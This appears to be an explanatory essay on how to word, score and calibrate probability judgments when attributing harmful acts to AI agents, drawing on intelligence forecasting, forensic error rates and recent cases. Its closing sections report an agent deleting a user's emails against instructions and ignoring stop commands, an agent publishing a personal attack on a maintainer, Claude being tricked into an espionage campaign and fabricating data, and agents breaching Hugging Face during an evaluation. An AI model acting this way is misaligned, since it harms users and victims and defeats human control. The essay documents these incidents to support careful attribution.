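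I suspect "slightly more probable if he did it" would cause less of the weak evidence effect, because it states which way the evidence points. It might cause more transposed conditionals, because a reader only has to drop the "if" to get "he probably did it". Both guesses are easy to test.

### Confidence mistaken for probability

In Kause and colleagues' survey, IPCC authors read "likely" as a lower probability when it came with a lower confidence level. Writers also mix probability with confidence. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites Friedman and Zeckhauser's finding that American analysts used probability words to show how confident they were.

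Surveys often produce a surplus of answers at exactly 50%, and many of these seem to mean "I have no idea". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, call this surplus the fifty-fifty blip. They found that it was smaller when the report gave a numerical range than when it gave only a word. The IPCC forbids its authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, but readers of a vague attribution may still take 50% to mean that they don't know.

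None of these experiments tested "we assess with high confidence that X did it", the form most public cyber attributions take. Given how people treat "likely, medium confidence", I expect most readers to take it as a very high probability, whatever the company meant, but an experiment should test this.

### Severity and the direction of the wording

Harris and Corner (2011) found that people read a probability word as a higher number when the outcome was severe than when it was neutral. If that holds for attributions, "likely" would sound stronger in "an agent likely deleted the hospital's records" than in "an agent likely renamed the files", even if the evidence were identical.

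Readers interpret negative words less consistently than positive ones. In an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers' estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". The two words should mirror each other, so when the only suspects are a human and an AI agent, a writer can use either word to express the same judgment. "It is likely that an AI agent did it" will give readers a more uniform idea of the odds than "it is unlikely that a human did it".

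Wording can also push people towards a decision. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain". A separate group gave both phrases the same probability. The first phrase draws attention to reasons why the treatment might work, and the second to reasons why it might not. Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. An investigator who writes that there is "some possibility" that an agent was involved may therefore be recommending an inquiry without intending to.

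### Language models as readers

Language models now draft and summarise many reports, so their use of probability words affects what people read. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attach to these words with the numbers people give. The models matched people on some words but not on others, and the results also diverged in Chinese contexts.

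*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can report someone else's uncertainty without mixing in its own. Seven of the ten models turned a speaker's words into numbers much as people do. But the models' numbers depended much more than people's on whether the speaker's statement was true.

That bias would matter for attributions. If a report says that an AI agent "probably" uploaded some packages, and the model summarising it has learned that agents rarely do such things, the summary might come out more doubtful than the report. Both tests used models that are now at least two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Editors can check their own model by giving it the same probability word in a plausible statement and an implausible one, and comparing the numbers it returns.

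### Numbers in the sentence

In every comparison of ways to present the IPCC's and ODNI's probability words, readers came closest to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that researchers unanimously criticise using words alone.

It is less clear whether adding a word to a numerical range helps readers. In their NATO experiment, Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an analyst's forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that an outcome was "likely", some that it had a "60% - 90% chance", and some read both. Both versions with numbers produced more agreement than the word alone on all three measures, and the combined version did no better than numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin also cite a medical study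 by Knapp and others, in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment much more when a word such as "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10".

Readers seem to take the meaning mainly from the number. But the official scales still require words, and many writers prefer them, so printing both is a sensible compromise. A Canadian intelligence unit did this from 2004 to 2011, putting scores out of ten beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because the figures might look like measurements, but they got used to them and paid more attention to their own judgments.

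An investigator who can be more exact than the official range should give a narrower one, as in "It is likely (70–80%) that an AI agent uploaded these packages," because people respond to the precision they are given. In the 2009 Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's gave their own ranges for "very likely" that were 11 points wide on average, compared with 23 for readers who saw the full official range.

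The experiments support stating the strength of evidence as a number first, with both propositions in the same sentence: "These package names are about five times more probable if an AI agent made the uploads than if a person did." If a laboratory's rules also require a verbal grade, it should come after the number, and "weak support" should not appear on its own.

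## How analysts' judgments are checked and corrected

If only half of the statements an analyst grades "70–80%" are true, the grade will mislead even readers who understand it. Researchers check for this by scoring many graded statements against the right answers.

### The Brier score

Most researchers use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

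An analyst who gives each of ten statements a 70% chance is underconfident if nine of them are true. Each true statement adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the total squared error and the false one adds 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.13. If the analyst had said 90% each time, the true statements would have added 0.01 each and the false one 0.81, for an average of 0.09.

Squaring the errors gives analysts a reason to be honest. Friedman and Zeckhauser show what happens under the "batting average" that many writers on intelligence recommend. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60% chance that Syria's president will survive the year. If she earns a point for naming the right outcome, she should simply predict survival and expect 0.6 points. Giving her credit in proportion to her stated probability doesn't help. Stating 60% and 40% earns her 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, so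 she still does better by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, if she believes the chance is q and states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an analyst believes an attribution is correct with probability q but states probability p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and lower scores are better. The stated probability appears only in the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 60%, her expected score is 0.24 when she says so and 0.40 when she claims certainty.

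The score also splits into parts that show what kind of mistake an analyst makes. Sort the statements into groups by the probability the analyst gave. Let N be the number of statements, o the share of them that were true, Nₖ the number in group k, fₖ the probability given to that group, and oₖ the share of the group that was true. Then

Brier score = o(1 − o) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(oₖ − o)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

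The first term depends only on the mix of cases. The second measures *discrimination*, or how well the analyst separates true statements from false ones, and the third measures *miscalibration*. Suppose agents made five of ten uploads and humans made the rest, and four analysts judge each upload. Three of the analysts sort the uploads into the same two piles. Their suspicious pile has four agent uploads and one human upload, and their unsuspicious pile has one agent upload and four human uploads.

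| Probability of an agent, for the two piles | Mix of cases | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every upload | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The analyst who answers 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. The analyst who claims certainty and the one who hedges sort the uploads as well as the one who says 80% and 20%, so a rule for adjusting their numbers would repair either score. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because adjusting the numbers cannot move a misplaced upload to the right group.

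### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Few intelligence agencies score their own analysts' accuracy. Researchers could score one Canadian unit because the internal versions of its reports put numbers out of ten beside the probability words. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of the unit's forecasts, written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Outside experts determined what had happened in each case.

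The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074. That score is the 0.240 contributed by the mix of cases, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration. The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events they called unlikely happened less often than they predicted, and events they called likely happened more often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy makers.

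Mandel and Barnes then corrected the forecasts by raising the odds to a power. With the best-fitting power, 2.2, a forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 92% (odds of about 11 to 1). This reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A cruder version, using only the unit's own scale, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. It changed 60% to 75%, 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%.

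Mandel and Barnes chose the power for adjusting the forecasts using the same forecasts they tested it on, so new forecasts would probably improve less. Turning 90% into certainty is also a bad idea outside a scoring exercise, because the analyst can't then express any doubt. Mandel and Barnes warn that readers may already be correcting for a source they know to be timid, so its forecasts would be corrected twice.

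About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too vague, or their outcomes too mixed, for a clear verdict. Giving those cases partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. It also found good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that accuracy drops substantially if readers supply their own meanings for the words.

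### Two thousand officials

Friedman (2025) reached nearly the opposite result in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, whose students come from more than forty countries. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so the task is closer to attribution than forecasting is.

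When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated higher were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Some of them answered in words instead of numbers, which made little difference. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

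The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. For 280 questions, Friedman gave half of the respondents one version, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. Investigators asked "Did an AI agent do this?" may therefore think an AI agent more likely than investigators asked "Did a person do this?" would. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once. In his example, American analysts in 2002 concentrated on whether the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing were for enriching uranium, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

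The Canadian and NATO results can both be right. The officials answered a survey quickly and alone, while the Canadian forecasts had gone through managers and colleagues, and the analysts might have had to defend them. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this accountability produced the caution. The researcher also chose the survey questions, while the Canadian analysts largely chose what to forecast. A question writer who likes surprising facts will make well-informed people look overconfident, and reversing the wording doesn't remove that effect. But people in a large forecasting tournament, answering different questions, were also somewhat overconfident, so the survey can't fully explain the overconfidence.

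Smaller studies also reach different results. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports, using analysts' estimates of the probability each forecast's wording implied. The forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

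A correction that works for one group can harm another, so an organisation has to measure its own analysts' accuracy. The Canadian rule turns 75% into 90%, which would make the surveyed officials' estimates much worse. Friedman's advice to treat a "likely" outcome as closer to 60% than 90% would have discarded much of the information in the Canadians' judgments.

### What rounding costs

The argument over whether analysts should express confidence in words or numbers is usually about whether they can tell 70% from 75%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its band on a verbal scale and measured how much the Brier score got worse. On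 ODNI's scale, "very likely" runs from 80 to 95%, so a forecast of 82% became 87.5%.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven probability terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, as with confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with "we believe" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the 2% of participants who did best each year. Their losses look very large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. A correct forecast of 99% adds 0.0001 to the Brier score, and rounding it down to 83% adds 0.028, almost 300 times as much. Their median losses were much smaller, at 1.7% for ODNI's terms and 54.7% for the three bands.

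ODNI's terms lose very little information for most forecasters, provided the reader takes each word to mean the middle of its band. That assumption is generous, given how people read "very likely". The loss from three bands matters more for attribution, because cyber attributions often come with a confidence rating and no probability. Friedman and colleagues treated these ratings as probabilities because analysts often use them that way.

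The tournament's questions covered only future events. Friedman and colleagues expect that people can make finer distinctions about the past and present, where there is less uncertainty, but they had no data to test this.

### Training, teams and averaging

The Good Judgment Project also tested ways of making people better calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 of its forecasts from three years. The project had randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught them to ask how often similar things had happened before, to average several opinions, and to watch for overconfidence. It also included a test with feedback on their results.

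| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly reduced people's confidence, while working in teams mainly improved their accuracy. Team members shared evidence and criticised each other's reasoning but did not have to agree on a number, which may be why they avoided the overconfidence that group discussion usually produces.

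Forecasters with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, even though all of them could see their scores. Those who rated themselves as experts on a question were no more reliable than the others. Even in this well-calibrated group, events that forecasters called 100% certain happened 84% of the time, and events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training over four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 12%, depending on the year. In the last year, they asked trained forecasters which lessons they had used. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar cases were the most accurate, though some questions may be easier to answer that way.

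Looking for similar cases means estimating the prior odds. Chang and colleagues point out that about 13% of countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in 2003, and about 17% of those in the Middle East did. They found no sign that American analysts had considered such rates before judging it highly probable that Iraq had these weapons. Iraq's own prior odds were higher because it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but an analyst who starts from 17% would still have to explain what raises the estimate to 90%.

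Much shorter training helps too. Before they began, some of Friedman's officials spent about two minutes learning how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't get this feedback. Nearly all the gain came from making less extreme judgments. But 0.274 is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The feedback is worth giving because it takes so little time, but it doesn't solve the problem, and the survey couldn't show whether the effect lasted.

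Averaging several people's estimates helps for an arithmetical reason. If two analysts give 60% and 90% to something that turns out to be true, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The squared error of their average estimate, 75%, is only 0.0625. If it turns out to be false, the figures are 0.585 and 0.5625. The gain is 0.0225 either way, which is the variance of the two estimates, so averaging always beats picking one of the analysts at random, though it may not beat picking the better one.

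*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) says that the project beat the simple average of the crowd through training, teamwork, putting the best forecasters together, and a better way of averaging, which gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because five independent clues that each justify 70% together justify more than 70%. It would be a mistake to apply it to estimates from security companies that have all read the same report.

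### AI models as forecasters

AI models have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on the kind of question used in these tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site, with ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. A team that averaged the forecasts of all 274 bots, including weak ones, lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

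In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. It had argued earlier, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), that superforecasters had a better Brier score than the best AI on questions drawn from prediction markets (0.039 against 0.059). The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about old human scores is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because people and bots competed in the same season.

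In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) takes it as settled that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and asks how far their skill extends to other kinds. Attribution is very different from ordinary forecasting questions. A tournament question has a date by which everyone will know the answer, and models and their builders can learn from thousands of past answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of solved attributions.

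### Forensic tests with known answers

Forensic researchers can measure error rates by taking prints from known fingers, giving examiners pairs to compare, and counting the mistakes. In the best-known test of this kind, a 2011 study for the FBI by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of the 3,628 comparisons where they reached a conclusion, or about once in 600. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Five examiners made all the false matches, and 85% of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match.

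A test by the Miami-Dade police department produced 42 false matches in 995 fingerprint comparisons, about one in 24. Perhaps 35 of these were clerical errors, such as ticking the wrong finger, and without them the rate is about one in 137. But these errors shouldn't be excluded so easily, because they can happen in real cases too.

These errors cap the likelihood ratio, as laboratory mistakes do with DNA. At one false match in 600, a reported match can have a ratio of at most about 600. On ENFSI's scale that is "moderately strong" support, well below the certainty fingerprint experts used to claim in testimony. The rate in casework could be higher or lower, since the volunteers knew they were taking a test and the pairs may have been easier or harder than usual.

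A colleague's check helps only if the colleague works independently. In the FBI study, no two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second opinion would have caught every one. In 2004, however, three FBI examiners and an outside expert agreed that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The later examiners knew about the earlier conclusion. The Spanish police then matched the fingerprint to another man.

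### Scoring a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio can't be shown true or false by a single case, but researchers can check a set of ratios from comparisons with known answers. A ratio of 100 is calibrated if the share of same-source pairs that receive it is 100 times the share of different-source pairs that do. SWGDAM's argument about chance matches also implies that no more than 1% of different-source pairs should get a ratio of 100 or more. If 5% do, the method's ratios are too high.

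For a single score, many researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez developed for recognising speakers by their voices:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio. A method that always reports a ratio of 1 gives no information and has a cost of 1. Lower is better, and a large ratio in the wrong direction raises the cost sharply. Suppose a voice test gives the right answer for 99% of same-speaker pairs and 99% of different-speaker pairs. Its results then justify a ratio of 99 for a match and 1/99 for a non-match. The table shows the cost if the laboratory reports those ratios, ratios further from 1, or ratios closer to 1.

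| Ratio reported for a match (inverse for a non-match) | Cllr |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 |

The test discriminates equally well in all three rows, so they differ only in calibration. Laboratories can correct miscalibration much as Mandel and Barnes corrected forecasts, by fitting an adjustment to pairs with known answers. Here the bold laboratory could take the square root of its ratios, which turns 10,000 into 100. The pairs must resemble the real cases, because a voice test calibrated on clear studio recordings can produce greatly overstated ratios for speech from a bad telephone line.

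### Why attributions are harder to score

Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of these, like attributions, explained the probable cause of a past or continuing event. The analysts assigned numerical probabilities only to forecasts, so nobody scored the explanations.

Cases are few, and the truth about many attacks never comes out. Suppose a company assigns 90% confidence to 20 attributions, and all 20 are settled. If 16 were right, the company looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated company would get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight. Reliably telling 90% accuracy from 80% would take closer to a hundred settled cases.

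The settled cases aren't a fair sample either. Suppose a company makes 100 attributions and 70 are right. Arrests or confessions confirm half of the right ones, but only a tenth of the wrong ones are exposed, because investigators mostly look in the wrong place. The public record then shows 35 right and 3 wrong, an accuracy of 92%. The record could be just as misleading in the other direction if guilty parties mostly stay silent and innocent ones mostly clear their names. If the truth came out in a tenth of the right cases and half of the wrong ones, the record would show 7 right and 15 wrong.

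Statements by the accused are weak evidence, because the accused have their own reasons for making them. Governments nearly always deny ordering an attack, whether or not they did. If 95% of innocent governments deny an accusation and 90% of guilty ones do, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of innocence. Claims of responsibility are stronger evidence, but criminals boast about attacks they didn't carry out, and spies pose as activists. A company accused of losing control of its AI agent has lawyers, customers and regulators to consider, so it might confirm involvement early to look responsible, or say as little as the law allows.

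Investigators can check some judgments with known-answer tests or by scoring the predictions that an attribution implies. For example, the claim that a group works for a particular government suggests that its later victims will be people of interest to that government. But this prediction would also come true if the group were freelance and sold what it stole to the same government.

### Accuracy of cyber attributions

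No government or security company is known to publish a record of how often its cyber attributions turn out to be right, so nobody knows how accurate they are, including those made with "high confidence".

The truth has come out only in individual cases. In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a clue pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the clue was forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. OpenAI's confirmation in the RubyGems case settled a more recent dispute.

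These cases prove that mistakes and forgeries happen, but they can't show how often, because people remember them for being unusual. Criminal charges are a poor guide to the error rate too, since suspects in state-sponsored attacks rarely stand trial, and prosecutors may have relied on the same evidence as the company that first named them.

A company could improve on this by recording the exact proposition, a probability, a date and what would settle the question for every attribution. It could then publish the results along with the number still unsettled. In the example with 35 right, 3 wrong and 62 unknown, it could claim only that its accuracy is between 35% and 97%. Mandel and Barnes could allow for their doubtful cases with a much narrower range because these were only a fifth of the total. For attributions, doubtful cases may well be the majority, and the range will stay wide until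 more of them are settled.

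## What it means to say that an AI system did it

A company that wants to score its attributions must first record exactly what it claimed. "An AI did it" is a poor record because it can stand for up to five claims, some of which may be true and others false.

| Proposition | Main rival |
|---|---|
| Software took the steps | A person typed the commands |
| The software was an AI agent | It was a fixed script |
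| The agent ran on a particular provider's model | It ran on another provider's model, or on one the operator hosted |
| A particular person or organisation was the operator | Someone else was, perhaps through a stolen account |
| Nobody asked for the act | The operator asked for it, or an outsider tricked the agent into it |

Each proposition needs its own evidence. A thousand uploads in a minute rule out a person typing, but not a twenty-line script. Scripts and agents differ in when the decisions are made. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) gives the example of a computer worm, which spreads by rules that its programmer wrote before releasing it. An AI agent chooses which weak points to attack and writes its attacks after launch, using what it finds. An agent can also write a script and run it a thousand times, in which case the script made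 every upload, but the agent decided to make them.

Evidence about who operates an agent is usually split between the victim and the model provider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent does outside the provider's systems. Even if they compare records, they can only identify the account, which someone may have stolen. If the operator also hosts the model, there are no provider records.

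The proposition that nobody asked for the act needs the most careful wording. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent whose operator wants fewer customers to cancel. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing people. The operator asked for fewer cancellations but not for harassment, so whether anyone asked for the act depends on which of these the investigator calls "the act". Forensic scientists separate source, activity and offence propositions for a similar reason.

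### Multiplying the parts

Suppose an investigator suspects that an AI company's own test agent made some harmful uploads, which would make the company both the provider and the operator. The investigator estimates a 96% chance that an AI agent, rather than a person or a script, made the uploads. If an agent did, there is an 85% chance that it was this company's. If it was, there is a 65% chance that nobody had told it to make them. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.65, or about 53%.

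| Claim | Probability | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent made the uploads | 96% | Almost certain |
| It was this company's agent, if an agent made them | 85% | Very likely |
| Nobody told it to, if it was this company's agent | 65% | Likely |
| All of the above | 53% | Roughly even chance |

Each part of the claim warrants a stronger confidence term than the whole claim does. An investigator who writes that the company's agent "almost certainly" made the uploads on its own initiative is using a term that fits a probability of 96% for a claim that is 53% likely.

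Reporting only the 53% can also mislead, because it leaves out how the other 47% divides. There is a 4% chance that no agent was involved, a 14% chance that the agent was someone else's, and a 29% chance that it was the company's and was following instructions. A reader who sees only "roughly even chance" would not know that there is an 82% chance that the company's agent made the uploads.

Separate figures are also easier to update. If the company confirms that the agent was its own, the probability of the whole claim rises from 53% to 65% and stays there until someone learns what the agent's instructions were. If the investigator cares only whether some agent acted without instructions, regardless of who built it, the probability is between 53% and 67%, depending on whether another company's agent would have had instructions.

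### Degrees of autonomy

Many cases fall between an agent that follows orders and one that nobody directed. Saito and colleagues propose five levels, based on how much a person decided when launching the system. They had wartime cyberattacks in mind, but the levels suit other acts too.

| Level | What the person fixes | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | "Run this script against this server at noon" |
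| 2 | Target and type of method | "Get into this server by guessing passwords" |
| 3 | Target | "Get into this server" |
| 4 | A range of targets | "Get into this company's servers" |
| 5 | An objective | "Find out what this industry is planning" |

An investigator can assign a level from the instructions alone, without reconstructing what the agent did next. Saito and colleagues found no technical governance tool that records the level, and they suggest that companies hosting agents log it at launch.

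The scale leaves out whether a person approved steps along the way, which Saito and colleagues treat as a separate matter. It also doesn't show whether the harm was part of the request. An agent asked to find out what an industry is planning could do so by reading its trade press, so an operator at level 5 may have wanted a break-in or may be appalled by one. Saito and colleagues describe a user who told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its record of the conversation. It then deleted emails and ignored commands to stop until the user killed the process. Saito and colleagues put this case at level 5, though the user had forbidden the deletions.

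Three reported cases show why an investigator should record all of these things separately.

| Case | Fixed by people at launch | Approved by people later | Did anyone ask for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Targets | Break-ins, use of stolen passwords, choice of data to take | Yes |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Method, and perhaps the type of target | Nothing in finding and exploiting flaws, according to Google | Yes |
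| Attack on a software maintainer, 2026 | General duties | Nothing, reportedly | Apparently not |

The exploit_agent system doesn't fit neatly on the five-level scale, which assumes that people choose the target before the method. The system's builders chose the method and left most of the targeting open.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and convinced Claude that they were security professionals running defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

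Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a person. The speed is excellent evidence that nobody typed each request, but much weaker evidence for the percentage, which depends on how one counts "work".

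In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The AI's share of the time was between 86% and 99%. But people approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take, so the AI's share was zero if measured by those decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results.

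The wording grew stronger as the story spread. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's shorter announcement, according to which the AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign", even though a campaign includes choosing the targets, which people did.

PC Gamer also reported scepticism about the figure, including from Dan Tentler, who co-founded a security company. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let outsiders check its account. Server addresses would help outsiders judge who ran the operation, but would tell them little about how much of the work Claude did, and Anthropic has its own model's records for that. Anthropic's full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the operation, and gives no evidence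 for it. A reader can reasonably accept most of the account of Claude's role and still have doubts about the Chinese state's role.

### The "fully automated" attack

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a hacking system that the company's researchers found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system's AI agents compare widely used software before and after each security update to infer which flaw the update fixed. They then write an attack on that flaw and launch the attack automatically.

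Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. A sentence he quotes from Google makes a narrower claim, that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Google also placed the threat at "Stage 5" of its own scale. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a news report for The Hill, describes Stage 5 as the stage where AI models carry out several parts of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. The two accounts are compatible if a person set the system up and then left it alone. Someone did at least set it up, because a configuration file told its user where to enter the access keys for automatic attacks.

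It is less clear what the system achieved. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had successfully hit with it, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The server held stolen data, but it also held password-guessing and network-searching tools that a person could have used. Neither Matthews nor Otto reports whether the system or a person using these tools obtained the data. The evidence that someone built a system able to attack without step-by-step direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that this system stole the data.

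Google named no group or government as the operator. It called the attackers Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, but such comments are easy to fake, and the description leaves a very large number of suspects. No single provider can have a complete record of the models' work, because the system combined leading commercial models with models that the attackers hosted themselves.

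Whether an event counts as the first also depends on what exactly is being claimed. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, during an evaluation that got out of hand. Google's claim is about attackers who intended to break in.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software package, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. According to Shambaugh's account, as summarised in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog about its work. The operator gave it few other instructions and did not review the post before it went out.

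On that account, an AI agent wrote the post, its operator had authorised it to blog, and nobody had asked it to attack anyone. The weakest part of the account is the operator's word, since a denial is only slight evidence of innocence. The agent's instructions and session record would be much better evidence, if someone independent could confirm that they were complete.

"The agent acted on its own" is too strong for this case even if the operator told the truth. The operator had made blogging and responding to the maintainers part of the agent's duties, and the agent supplied the target and the content.

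### "AI-driven" ransomware

A loosely worded claim can inflate a statistic as well as a single attribution. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a security company, referred in its subtitle to 80% of ransomware attacks being "AI-driven". In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The underlying claim, based on a review of about 2,800 incidents, was that groups that use AI had carried out about 80% of attacks. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper attributed AI use to nearly every major ransomware group without evidence. MIT withdrew the paper later that year.

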